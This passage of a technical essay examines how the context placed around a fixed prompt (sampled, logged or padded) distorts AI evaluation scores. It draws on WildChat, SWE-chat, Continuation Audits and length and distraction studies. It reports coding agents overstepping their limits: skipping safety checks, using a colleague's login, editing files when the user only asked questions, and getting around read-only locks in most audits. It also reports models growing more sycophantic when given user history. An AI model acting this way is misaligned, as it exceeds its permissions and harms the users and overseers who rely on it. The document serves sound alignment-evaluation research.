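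A = ( w₁ s(c₁, t) + … + wₙ s(cₙ, t) ) / ( w₁ + … + wₙ ), where wᵢ = p(t | cᵢ)

This is importance weighting. Text that follows *t* needs no weights, because the model can simply continue from *c* and *t*.

The difficulty is that a few contexts usually get most of the weight. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted contexts would be as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = ( w₁ + … + wₙ )² / ( w₁² + … + wₙ² )

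If four contexts have normalized weights of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.97, the effective sample size is 1 / (3 × 0.0001 + 0.9409), or about 1.06. Running all four gives the evaluator about as much information as one equally weighted context would. If a coding agent skips a safety check only in the fourth context, the weighted average rate of skipping is 0.97, but if it skips the check only in the other three, the rate is 0.03.

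Longer texts make the weights more uneven, because the ratios between token probabilities multiply. If each of 20 tokens is twice as likely after one context as after another, the weights differ by a factor of 2²⁰, which is over a million.

Unusual texts are even harder. Suppose *t* is "Use Priya's login, she won't mind", and only one in 10,000 texts that the model writes freely would lead up to such a sentence. A sample of 1,000 contexts then has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the average will depend on whichever irrelevant contexts happen to make the sentence slightly more likely. The effective sample size may not reveal this problem, because if all 1,000 contexts are equally bad, their weights are similar and the formula returns a figure near 1,000.

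Torroba Hennigen and Kim had a related problem when converting BERT-based scores into probabilities for whole texts. They had to divide the scores by a total, which they estimated using samples from GPT-2. They report in a footnote that the estimate was quite poor.

An infilling model can make the weights more even, because it writes contexts that already fit *t*. If it draws *c* with probability *r(c | t)*, the right weight is *p(c) × p(t | c) / r(c | t)*. The evaluator needs to know *r* for every context, which may not be possible with a commercial model. Even when *r* is known, the estimate is poor if the infilling model rarely writes the contexts that matter.

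### Replacing one word: input marginalization

When only one word varies, this sampling is unnecessary because a computer can go through the likely replacements. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) does this to measure how much each word contributes to a classifier's decision. Its aim is similar to that of Anchors, but it replaces words with BERT's predictions instead of a placeholder. The word being replaced is the context, and the rest of the sentence is the fixed text.

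If *x* is the sentence, *x₋ᵢ* the sentence without its *i*-th word and *y* the classifier's decision, the averaged score is:

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = sum over words v of p(v | x₋ᵢ) × p(y | x₋ᵢ with v at position i)

BERT supplies the first factor and the classifier the second. The attribution of the word, meaning its estimated contribution, is the drop in log odds when the average replaces the original:

attribution = log₂ odds of p(y | x) − log₂ odds of p(y | x₋ᵢ)

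where the odds of a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*).

In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, an attribution of about 2.5, which is a lot for a comma. BERT offers "a" for that position with probability 0.009, and the classifier then gives 0.977. It offers "not" with probability 0.002, and the classifier gives 0.457. Suppose for simplicity that the comma itself has the remaining 0.989. The average is:

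0.989 × 0.979 + 0.009 × 0.977 + 0.002 × 0.457 ≈ 0.978

The attribution is now about 0.07, so the comma hardly matters, which seems right. Kim and colleagues say the larger drop came from the strangeness of the padded sentence. The same objection applies to the placeholders in Anchors.

The researchers tested input marginalization on 700 film-review sentences by replacing words in order of attribution, starting with the most important, and recording how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. The replacement words again came from BERT. A smaller area under the confidence curve means that a method better identified the important words. Input marginalization scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for zeroing out each word and 0.517 for using an "unknown word" symbol.

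In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced the ranking and then showed that it depends on the metric. Input marginalization and the metric both used BERT to replace words, which gave input marginalization an advantage. When the metric deleted words instead, input marginalization came last of four methods, and simply deleting each word came first. That metric is biased toward deletion, so they also removed the highest-rated words from the training data and retrained the classifier. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy fell to 74.6% using simple deletion's ratings and 76.2% using input marginalization's, so the words simple deletion rated highest were slightly more important. When they removed more words, there was no significant difference.

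Their other objection follows from the formula. When BERT gives nearly all the probability to the original word, the average is nearly the original score, so the attribution is close to zero however the classifier uses the word. For example, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979 in "a good stepping stone" and "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in "hot air balloons". Pham and colleagues replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random numbers three times, and the attributions of these words stayed near zero each time.

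This weakens another piece of evidence for the method. Kim and colleagues reported that words with neutral sentiment got an average attribution of 0.053, compared with 0.175 from zeroing out. Many neutral words, such as "of" and "the", are easy to predict from their neighbours, so they would get low attributions even if the classifier relied on them.

Plausible replacements did help in one setting. LIME, another explanation method, removes about half of the words at a time. When Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with the words BERT predicted as most likely, the explanations improved on several of the tests that involve retraining, though they didn't match human judgments any better. Pham and colleagues also found that deleting a single word barely reduces a classifier's accuracy. Plausibility may therefore matter more when most of the input changes, as it does when an evaluator replaces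 a whole conversation.

### The usual associations of a text

The problem with "hot" is an extreme case of something that affects every context drawn from *p(c | t)*. A generator conditioned on the fixed text reproduces whatever usually appears with it. This makes the contexts plausible, but it can mislead an evaluator who wants to know the effect of the text itself.

In the previous section's comparison of "Just do it" with "Please go ahead", suppose that a coding agent skips the safety check in 30% of impatient conversations and 10% of calm ones, and that the wording of the last message makes no difference. A language model asked to write conversations that end in "Just do it" might make 80% of them impatient, compared with only 20% for "Please go ahead". The agent would then skip the check in 26% of the first set and 14% of the second. The evaluator would measure a gap of 12 percentage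 points, caused entirely by the difference in contexts.

Putting both phrases in every context removes the gap. But some of the contexts will suit only one of the phrases, so the test loses some of the plausibility that was the reason for using a language model. The right comparison depends on the question. The impatience of users who write "Just do it" is relevant if the company wants to know how often the check gets skipped when users write that phrase, but not if it wants to know whether to put the phrase in a template.

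Even for the question about users, the text reflects the generator's associations, which may differ from those in a particular service. "Why is this so slow?" may suggest web pages and databases to a model trained on the internet, while most people who send it to a courier firm's assistant are waiting for a delivery. The evaluator can state the setting in the instruction, but only if they already know it. Unusual contexts, in which a familiar request means something different, will be rare in the sample for the same reason that "compressed" is rare before "air balloons".

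A flaw like the one in the input marginalization metric can occur here too. If the model that wrote the contexts also checks whether they are plausible, it is likely to rate them as plausible, because it generated them using its own probabilities. People, or a model from a different developer, would provide a better check.

### Diversity, plausibility and how to measure them

Language models tend to repeat themselves, and people usually counter this by raising the temperature. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the next word is "website" with probability 0.8 and "van" with 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Qian and Levy used a temperature of 1.8 for one of their infilling models because its completions were less varied than those of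 the others. But a high temperature also makes words that don't fit more likely, and in a long context one bad word can make all the text after it worse.

Truncation works in the other direction. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* likeliest tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some total, such as 0.9. Both remove nonsense, along with some rare but sensible words. When Brooks and colleagues sampled from BERT's unaltered probabilities, it recovered two missing tokens in 23.7% of cases, compared with 26.1% at a temperature of 0.25. The lower temperature gave more typical and, by construction, less varied text.

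Settings like these change *Q*, but the results can still look fine. *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026) notes that temperature and truncation often shift the generated distribution away from the training data's, and that valid samples are no evidence that the two distributions match.

Another remedy is to remove near-duplicates. *STELLAR* converts each test input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops inputs whose cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.8. This makes the set more diverse, but it also changes each topic's share. Suppose 70 of 100 generated chats are about slow websites, and removing near-duplicates leaves only five of those. If the other 30 chats stay, the share of website chats falls from 70% to 14%. An evaluator who wants to preserve the generator's proportions can count each of the five 14 times.

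Using several generators can reduce the influence of any one model's habits. *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a test of how well models write specifications for programs, took its test inputs from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max for this reason. On average, the inputs ran 96.3% of the statements in the programs and 93.6% of the branches. Coverage is much harder to establish for a conversation, which has no list of statements and branches to check.

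*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025) found that larger models didn't always write more diverse user stories than smaller ones. User stories are short descriptions of what a piece of software should do. Stories written by students scored 98.6% for diversity, far above those of any model tested. The study recommends judging diversity together with coverage of the requirements, since stories can be varied but irrelevant.

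The simplest measure of diversity is the average distance between embeddings. Two chats can be far apart on this measure because they mention different names and products, even though they put the tested model in the same situation. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a program can count the distinct and useful results a model produces in *k* attempts. The paper reports that simple measures of variation didn't reliably recover this number.

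Some tools build diversity into the search. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) scores each failing input by its distance from the nearest failure already found. This helps find many kinds of failure, but the search favours inputs that fail, so the share of tested inputs that fail isn't an estimate of how often the application fails in use.

For an averaged score, it makes more sense to start from the features that could affect the behaviour. For the safety check, these might be the user's mood, the length of the conversation, and whether the agent has already asked for permission. The evaluator can label each context by these features and count the combinations. The formula for effective sample size also works here, with the share of each kind of context in place of the weights. For example, if 90 of 100 chats are about websites and the other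 ten are each about a different topic, the effective number of topics is 1 / (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²), or about 1.2, even though the set covers 11.

Plausibility has to be measured separately, for example by having people who haven't seen the instruction rate the contexts. These ratings don't measure whether the tested model takes the contexts for real use. An evaluator can then generate contexts at several temperatures and compare diversity, plausibility and the averaged score at each. If the skipped-check rate is 12% at a temperature of 0.7 and 13% at 1.2, the choice of temperature hardly matters. If the rate rises from 12% to 30%, the evaluator has to find out whether the extra failures come from realistic situations that the lower temperature missed or from garbled text.

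## The case for surroundings taken from real conversations

People who prefer real contexts argue that neither a language model nor the evaluator knows how people use a particular service. They say the contexts should therefore come from logs of real conversations, with the fixed text inserted into them.

Records of real conversations contain things that an evaluator might not think to ask a generator for. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions between software developers and coding agents. Requests to explain existing code made up 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for requests to write new code. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Most coding tests give complete instructions at the start and include no pushback from users.

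Real context can also change the result of a test. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) gave models two weeks of interaction history from each of 38 users. The models tended to agree with users more than they did without the history, though the effect depended on the type of context and was largest for stored user profiles.

If the fixed text is common, the evaluator can search the logs for it and use the contexts where it appeared. Most texts evaluators want to test, such as "Use Priya's login, she won't mind", are too rare or specific to find this way, so the evaluator has to insert them into logged conversations.

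### Joining a fixed text to a record

The simplest method is to append the text to the end of a recorded session. Ivanov and Africa do this in LURE (live-usage replay evaluations), published in 2026. According to Lim and Neo, LURE replays a real agent session and then adds a single request relevant to alignment (whether the model acts as people intend). Every tested model can receive the same input, which makes the models easy to compare. Lim and Neo object that one request can't reveal behaviour that develops over several turns.

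An evaluator can also replace the last user message in a recorded conversation with the fixed text, so that the text appears where the user did write something. But many recorded conversations are too short for this. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, about 59% of conversations have only one user message, and replacing it would leave the fixed text with no conversation around it.

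OpenAI makes its forecasts from production conversations without inserting any text into them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same approach to WildChat, keeping the user's last message and regenerating only the model's reply. This avoids awkward joins, but each conversation ends with a different message, so no text stays fixed across the test.

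A third method is to cut a real session partway through and have another model play the user from there, so everything after the cut is machine-written. The simulated user can take a few messages to lead up to the situation the evaluator wants to test.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) keep even less of the record in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They logged their institute's use of Claude Code, had a language model summarise the task in each session, and ran the summarised tasks in a simulated environment. The tasks come from real use, but the simulator generates all the user messages and tool results.

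### When the text doesn't fit

Suppose the fixed text is "Push it and open a pull request", which asks a coding agent to publish its changes for review. If the evaluator inserts this text at random points in real sessions, it will sometimes follow a finished feature and sometimes a question about what a function does. In the second case there is nothing to push, so the test has the same problem as one that uses random contexts.

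The obvious remedy is to use only the points where the request makes sense, but then the contexts are no longer a random sample of the records. A random sample of all points isn't the right target either, because users don't send the request at random. In the notation of the first section, the target population is:

P(c) = R(c) × u(t | c) / (sum of R × u over all contexts)

Here *R(c)* is how often context *c* occurs, as a fraction of all the points in real use where a user could write, and *u(t | c)* is the probability that the user writes *t* in that context. This is the same rule as in the previous section, with real users in place of the language model.

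Suppose 80% of the points are in short sessions and 20% in long ones. Users ask for a push at 1% of the points in short sessions and 6% of those in long ones. The request makes sense at half of the points in short sessions and all of those in long ones. If the agent oversteps its instructions in 5% of short sessions and 20% of long ones, the averages are:

| Where the request goes | Short sessions | Long sessions | Average rate of overstepping |
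|---|---|---|---|
| At random points | 80% | 20% | 8% |
| Wherever it makes sense | 67% | 33% | 10% |
| Where users send it | 40% | 60% | 14% |

Choosing points where the request makes sense moves the average in the right direction here, but not far enough, because it treats every suitable point as equally likely. A different rule could move the average in the wrong direction. For example, an evaluator who picks the point where the request reads most smoothly might end up with mostly tidy sessions, which give the agent less reason to overstep.

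If the records contain enough similar requests, the evaluator can use them to estimate *u(t | c)* and weight each point by that estimate. This is better than using a language model's estimate, which would bring back the generator's associations. Even a few hundred push requests would show whether they tend to come in long sessions.

An abrupt join between the context and the fixed text can be realistic. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *WildChat* that users often change topics within a conversation. One user asked whether a phrase was a compliment in Chinese, then asked for the equation of a circle. A self-contained request can therefore plausibly follow an unrelated chat, but "Why is this so slow?" would look out of place because "this" would have nothing to refer to.

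In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by choosing fixed texts and contexts that fit together in any combination. They wanted to know whether models take sides when people ask for help writing about political issues. The fixed text was the name of an issue, such as "AI regulation", and the context was the rest of the request. Annotators turned real requests into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and removing anything specific to it, but they kept the spelling mistakes, as in "write me a poeem about [blank]".

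Combining 212 issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, with 3,916 templates gave 2,490,576 prompts. Every issue appeared in every template. A fair comparison of "Just do it" and "Please go ahead" likewise requires putting both in the same contexts. In November 2024, each of the eight models tested took the same stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues.

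This design loses the link between an issue and the way people ask about it. Few people who want a text about the Holocaust ask for a chaotic rap, but the rap template counts as much for that issue as any other template. The annotators also removed duplicates from the 5,362 templates they first produced, so common requests get too little weight.

### Continuation Audits

Lim and Neo developed the most detailed example of cutting a session and continuing it, which they call Continuation Audits. They started with the 5,851 sessions in the first release of SWE-chat and kept the Claude Code sessions in which the user wrote in English and the agent had written all the code saved to the project. They then excluded 50 sessions reserved for measuring realism and any that other researchers had labelled as containing misbehaviour. This left the 716 sessions mentioned in the first section. The 100 sessions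 they drew from this pool had at least six turns each, with a median of eight.

Each audit has four steps:

1. A language model reads the session and a description of the situation to be tested, and ranks the points where the audit could take over. The audit starts from the top-ranked point, which is always just after the agent has finished responding.
2. The tested model receives everything before the cut as its own history.
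3. The auditor continues in the user's voice for at most three exchanges.
4. A judge reads the whole transcript but scores only what the tested model did after the cut.

One situation is the colleague's login described in the first section. In another, the agent has to change a file that turns out to be read-only. In the third, the user only asks questions, such as why something is slow, and never requests a change. Lim and Neo tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in all three situations on each of the 100 sessions, making 900 audits.

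They measured realism on 90 of these audits. As reported in the first section, the continuations had a win rate of 0.42, nearly equal to the 0.43 of their source sessions. Scenarios that Petri built from scratch for the same situations scored only 0.29, so starting from a real session seems to help a lot. But the comparison is less precise than 90 audits might suggest, because the audits came from only ten sessions, each continued nine times, and 92% of the variance in realism was between sessions. The tested model accounted for 0.3% of the variance and the situation for 0.1%.

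Lim and Neo treated the sessions as the independent units and found a difference of −0.012 between continuations and source sessions, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to +0.015. Some of the similarity arises because each continuation includes the real text before the cut. DeepSeek V4 Flash both wrote the continuations and judged their realism, so its judgments may not account for its own writing habits.

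The situation affected behaviour much more than it affected realism. The table gives the number of audits out of 100 in which the judge found the behaviour in question.

| Situation | Behaviour | Lowest of the three models | Highest of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague's login | Using it | 1 | 6 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Questions only | Changing files anyway | 6 | 31 (Kimi K3) |
| Read-only file | Getting around the lock | 87 | 94 (GPT-5.6 Terra) |

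The rates differ far more between situations than between models. However, each situation has its own definition of misbehaviour, and making a file writable is a much smaller step than using someone else's login. Lim and Neo also scored all the audits on a common scale from 1 to 10 for how far the agent went beyond its instructions. On this scale, the situation still mattered more than the model, but by a smaller margin. Each model's average varied by 0.47 to 0.67 points across situations, while the models differed by at most 0.43 points within a situation.

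Changing the context within one situation had a larger effect. Lim and Neo repeated the read-only test with a project rule that told the agent not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around the lock in any audit, and Kimi K3 did so in 13 of 100. An average over sessions without such a rule would be a poor guide to behavior in projects that have one.

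The low rates of misuse for the colleague's login are harder to interpret. In several audits, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the login, so it had no chance to misuse it, but the average counts these audits as good behaviour. If the login had appeared in only half of the audits, 6 cases of misuse in 100 audits would mean a rate of 12% when the agent had the opportunity.

The choice of cut also affects what the averages mean. Lim and Neo tested every situation on the same 100 sessions and dropped none for a poor fit. But the model that chose the cuts saw the situation first and picked the most suitable point in each session. The averages therefore describe how the agent behaves at points that favour setting up the situation, and they include only one point per session, however often the situation might arise there. Running the same sessions from randomly chosen cuts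 would show how much this matters, though the auditor would have to write more of the lead-up itself.

A recorded session also lacks part of the original context. SWE-chat doesn't include the agents' system prompts (their standing instructions), so Lim and Neo wrote a short replacement. The auditor didn't have the project's real files and had to invent their contents when the agent opened them. The history came from Claude Code, but none of the tested models was a Claude model. The tested models might behave differently when continuing their own work, and the study didn't measure whether they detected that a different model had produced the history.

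### WildChat

Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to people who agreed to have their chats published. It contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in about 76% of them, so an evaluator who uses those conversations as contexts today gives the tested model a history with replies from a much weaker model.

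WildChat conversations average about 2.5 turns, and only 3.7% have more than ten. In Sheahan and Carroll's random sample of roughly 100,000, 3% consisted of a single message containing only a greeting. WildChat provides many openings but few long histories, and it has nothing like the sequence of commands and results in an agent's session. When OpenAI tested WildChat as a source of forecasts, the errors were larger for failures connected with such sessions.

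The collection also has an unusual mix of users. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so Zhao and colleagues expect that most users worked in or around computing. Others came from Reddit forums where people had shared the link. Anonymity may have attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic.

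Small groups of people can also contribute a large share of a corpus. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Röttger and colleagues sorted political prompts from WildChat and four other collections into 396 groups, and 94 of these contained only near-identical prompts from a single collection.

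Having several conversations from the same person affects the sampling error as well as the representativeness of the contexts. WildChat has about five conversations per IP address, and conversations from the same person tend to be alike, so a thousand random conversations may contain less information than a thousand from different people. The evaluator can draw one conversation from each address, but the average then describes the typical user and gives less weight to people who use the service heavily.

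A newer release extends the data to July 2025, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of age. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations and new addresses in the later months. This activity didn't look like ordinary conversation, so the study avoided most of it by using only data from before September 2024.

### SWE-chat

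SWE-chat is more recent and has longer sessions. Developers contribute by installing Entire.io, a tool that saves their sessions with a coding agent alongside the code in a public project. By September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had collected almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, more than three times as many as in the April release that Lim and Neo used. *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents built from such records, also draws on smaller donated collections, including DataClaw and traces from the Hyperswitch project.

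The contributors are early adopters of one tool and work in public, so the corpus contains no private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Agents may struggle more with a company's undocumented old code, or do better with its well-organised libraries, and the corpus can't show which.

Some failures are missing too. A session enters the corpus only when the developer saves code to the project, so if someone gives up and throws away all the agent's work, the session may never appear. A language model rated the recorded sessions for success, and they averaged 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the average would fall to 65.9 if abandoned sessions, scored as zero, made up 10% of the total, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%. The missing sessions are also the ones with frustrated users and broken code, which are likely to be important contexts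 for testing whether agents take shortcuts.

Samples of coding sessions go out of date quickly. Between February and the most recent months in the data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%. The share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% in the April release to 69% in September. Some of these changes may come from new projects joining the data, but an average weighted to match the April release would already be out of date either way.

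### Consent, privacy and filtering

WildChat users had to accept an agreement on data collection and then confirm separately that their chats could be published. SWE-chat's contributors chose to log their sessions and put them in public projects, and Baumann and colleagues kept only projects whose licences allow redistribution. Asking for permission is necessary, but it affects who is in the sample. People with medical worries or confidential work have good reasons to refuse, so their conversations are probably less common in public corpora than in real use.

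Both research groups used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. WildChat also replaces IP addresses with codes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these codes, together with browser details, could let someone link conversations from the same user, even though the dataset doesn't link them directly.

Removing private details can damage the contexts. SWE-chat's processing rightly deletes passwords and access keys to protect privacy, but a test about misusing a login depends on those details, so the auditor has to invent new ones. If a marker replaces every name in a conversation, the text may also look unnatural to the tested model.

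An organisation can avoid publication by using its own logs, as Souly and colleagues did, but outsiders then can't check the contexts. The logs in that study also came from a narrow group of users, the staff of one government institute.

Evaluators usually filter a corpus further before using it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, removed those that the model had refused immediately and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. This filter is reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but in a test of refusals it would remove many of the conversations in which a refusal is likely, even though every conversation left in the sample would be real.

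## Does unnatural surrounding text change what is measured?

Real conversations are hard to get and go out of date quickly, while random or unrelated text is easy to produce. If models behaved the same way in both, evaluators would have little reason to use real conversations. Several research groups have tested whether surrounding text affects models by holding a text fixed and changing only what surrounds it. Nearly all of them measured accuracy at grammar, reasoning or finding facts rather than conduct, such as whether an agent skips a safety check, so their results apply to conduct only by analogy.

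### Grammar judgements

*Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 and five OPT models, all long out of date. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They put the same prefix, up to 1,000 tokens long, before both sentences and recorded how much accuracy changed.

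| Text before the pair | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences testing the same rule | Up to 20 points higher |
| Ungrammatical sentences breaking the same rule | Over 70 points lower for the largest model, with prefixes over 700 tokens |
| Grammatical sentences testing other rules | Slightly higher |
| Ungrammatical sentences breaking other rules | Up to 20 points lower |
| Wikipedia text | No significant change |

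Matched sentences had larger effects as the prefix got longer, but longer Wikipedia passages had no more effect than short ones. This supports using unrelated text as context, since a thousand tokens of it didn't disturb the measurement.

However, the score compares two sentences after the same prefix, so the part that depends only on the context, *b(c)* in the earlier notation, cancels out. That part wouldn't cancel out in a test that reports a single rate, such as how often an agent skips a check.

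The Wikipedia passages were also grammatical, unlike random tokens and shuffled words. Ungrammatical sentences in the context lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, even when they broke a different rule than the test pair did. Sinha and colleagues didn't try random tokens, and they note that ungrammatical Wikipedia text might have had a small effect. Their result therefore supports using unrelated passages as context, but not strings of random words.

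The biggest problem is that the large changes came from prefixes resembling the test sentences, and real conversations are full of such text. A user who drops verb endings in one message will probably drop them in the next. An average over unrelated passages would be close to the score with no context, but could be far from the score in that user's conversation.

### Padding around a reasoning problem

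Unrelated text does more harm when the model has to reason. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) wrote true-or-false questions that require two facts. For example, one paragraph states that Ethan Washington is in John's living room, and another states that the room has a marble floor. The question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. They kept the two paragraphs fixed and added padding to lengthen the input from about 250 tokens to 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000. Average accuracy across five models of the time fell from 0.92 to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens, which is far below the models' maximum input length.

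The researchers used three kinds of padding: repetitions of the two key paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions of the same type, and passages from books. Accuracy fell as the input got longer with all three. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repetition lowered accuracy less than irrelevant text did. Book passages mostly lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other questions, although the researchers had expected the book passages to be easier to ignore. Most models did better when the key paragraphs were next to each other than when padding separated them, and accuracy was often highest when both came at the end.

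The padding also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. With longer inputs, some models answered "false" more often than "true", even though half of the correct answers were "true". Some replied that the text didn't contain enough information, despite being told to choose one. An evaluator measuring how often a model declines to answer would have recorded an increase caused by the padding.

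Whether padding helps or hurts can depend on the score. When Levy and colleagues asked the models to predict the next word of the same texts, next-word accuracy rose with length and had a correlation of −0.95 with accuracy on the reasoning questions. Padding that is harmless for one score may therefore be harmful for another.

These models are old, but Rodionov and colleagues found similar effects in recent ones. Besides the science questions described earlier, they used IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems with short answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the problem appeared alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, as the second problem in a chat, and as one of two problems in a single message.

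| Model | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second in a chat | One of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 52.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 67.0 |

Putting two problems in one message lowered accuracy most, by about 10 to 20 points, but it also changes the task, because the model has to solve both. Shakespeare as context lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 9.8 points, and an earlier problem in the chat lowered it by 0.3 to 7.5. With only 400 problems, the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

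The amount of written reasoning changed much more. The largest reduction was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the science questions in the second turn of a chat. It wrote 3,334 tokens of reasoning on average instead of 12,927, with almost no loss of accuracy. Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception, writing slightly more reasoning when a mathematics problem came second in a chat.

A comparison between models can be unfair even when every model gets the same padding. On the science questions, Kimi K2 Thinking was 3.3 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b when the question stood alone and 20.4 points ahead when the question followed a passage of Shakespeare. Most of the 20.4-point gap reflects how well each model handles irrelevant text.

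Rodionov and colleagues also looked at which part of the reasoning got shorter. On an easier set of mathematics problems, when the problem followed text from Shakespeare, Qwen3-32B wrote 12.4% fewer tokens before its first candidate answer and 36.1% fewer after it, so most of the lost reasoning was checking.

To rule out differences in the reasoning itself, they removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write 64 new ones, varying only the text before the problem. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% after 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 46% after 16,000. In a related experiment, they asked the model how confident it was in the same partial solutions. It chose the highest confidence level for 62.0% of them with no added text and 90.4% after 16,000 tokens.

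The effect doesn't depend on the padding being unrelated to mathematics. Replacing Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and proofs barely changed the scores, from 64.0% to 63.5% for gpt-oss-120b and from 67.8% to 68.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Old files and error messages in a coding agent's context may have the same effect, although the study didn't test realistic sessions. If they do, a score on a problem placed after Shakespeare would represent the agent's performance better than a score on the problem alone.

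### Length

Length itself is one possible explanation for these effects. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler between them. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

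Du and colleagues then tried to remove the content of the filler. They first replaced the essays with blank space, then masked the filler so the model couldn't use it but the words after it kept the same position numbers. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy on the exam questions fell by 21.1 points for Llama and 11.8 for Mistral 7B. They concluded that length alone lowers accuracy. Commercial models of the time were less sensitive, at least to blank space. GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the exam questions and 7.0 on school mathematics problems.

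Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this conclusion. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, then asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. Masking creates long gaps in the position numbers, which did not occur in the model's training, so masking itself affects accuracy.

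Blank space also affects scores. On exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% if the filler was neutral text, 53.9% if it was masked and 36.0% if it was blank space.

This removes much of the evidence that length alone does harm, but it doesn't settle whether length harms reasoning. The retrieval results come from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters, and the exam questions had no visible filler longer than 4,096 tokens. Levy and colleagues' repeated paragraphs are better evidence that length can affect reasoning, because they added nothing irrelevant. Liu provides some of the best support for random contexts in fact-finding tasks, since random words did almost no harm.

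If length has an effect, drawing more contexts of the same length measures that effect more precisely but does not remove it. A mismatch in length is, however, a fairly easy part of the representativeness error to correct. The evaluator can sample the lengths of the random contexts from those of real conversations, which requires token counts but none of the private text.

### Distraction

The content of the added text can matter far more than its length. Liu also filled the context with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of sentences in the same form as the one containing the answer, and Qwen2.5-1.5B then answered correctly only 11% to 21% of the time.

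Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word, such as a second code for the river. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models tested had accuracies of 97% to 100% when no sentence did this, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. This may help explain why similar paragraphs lowered accuracy less than book passages in the true-or-false tests. Levy and colleagues left out any paragraph that mentioned the people or things in the question, so the padding couldn't contradict the key facts.

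In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber found that added text can lower accuracy even without contradictions. They asked 18 models for the best writing advice that the narrator had received from a college classmate. Adding one sentence with advice from someone else, such as a college professor, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

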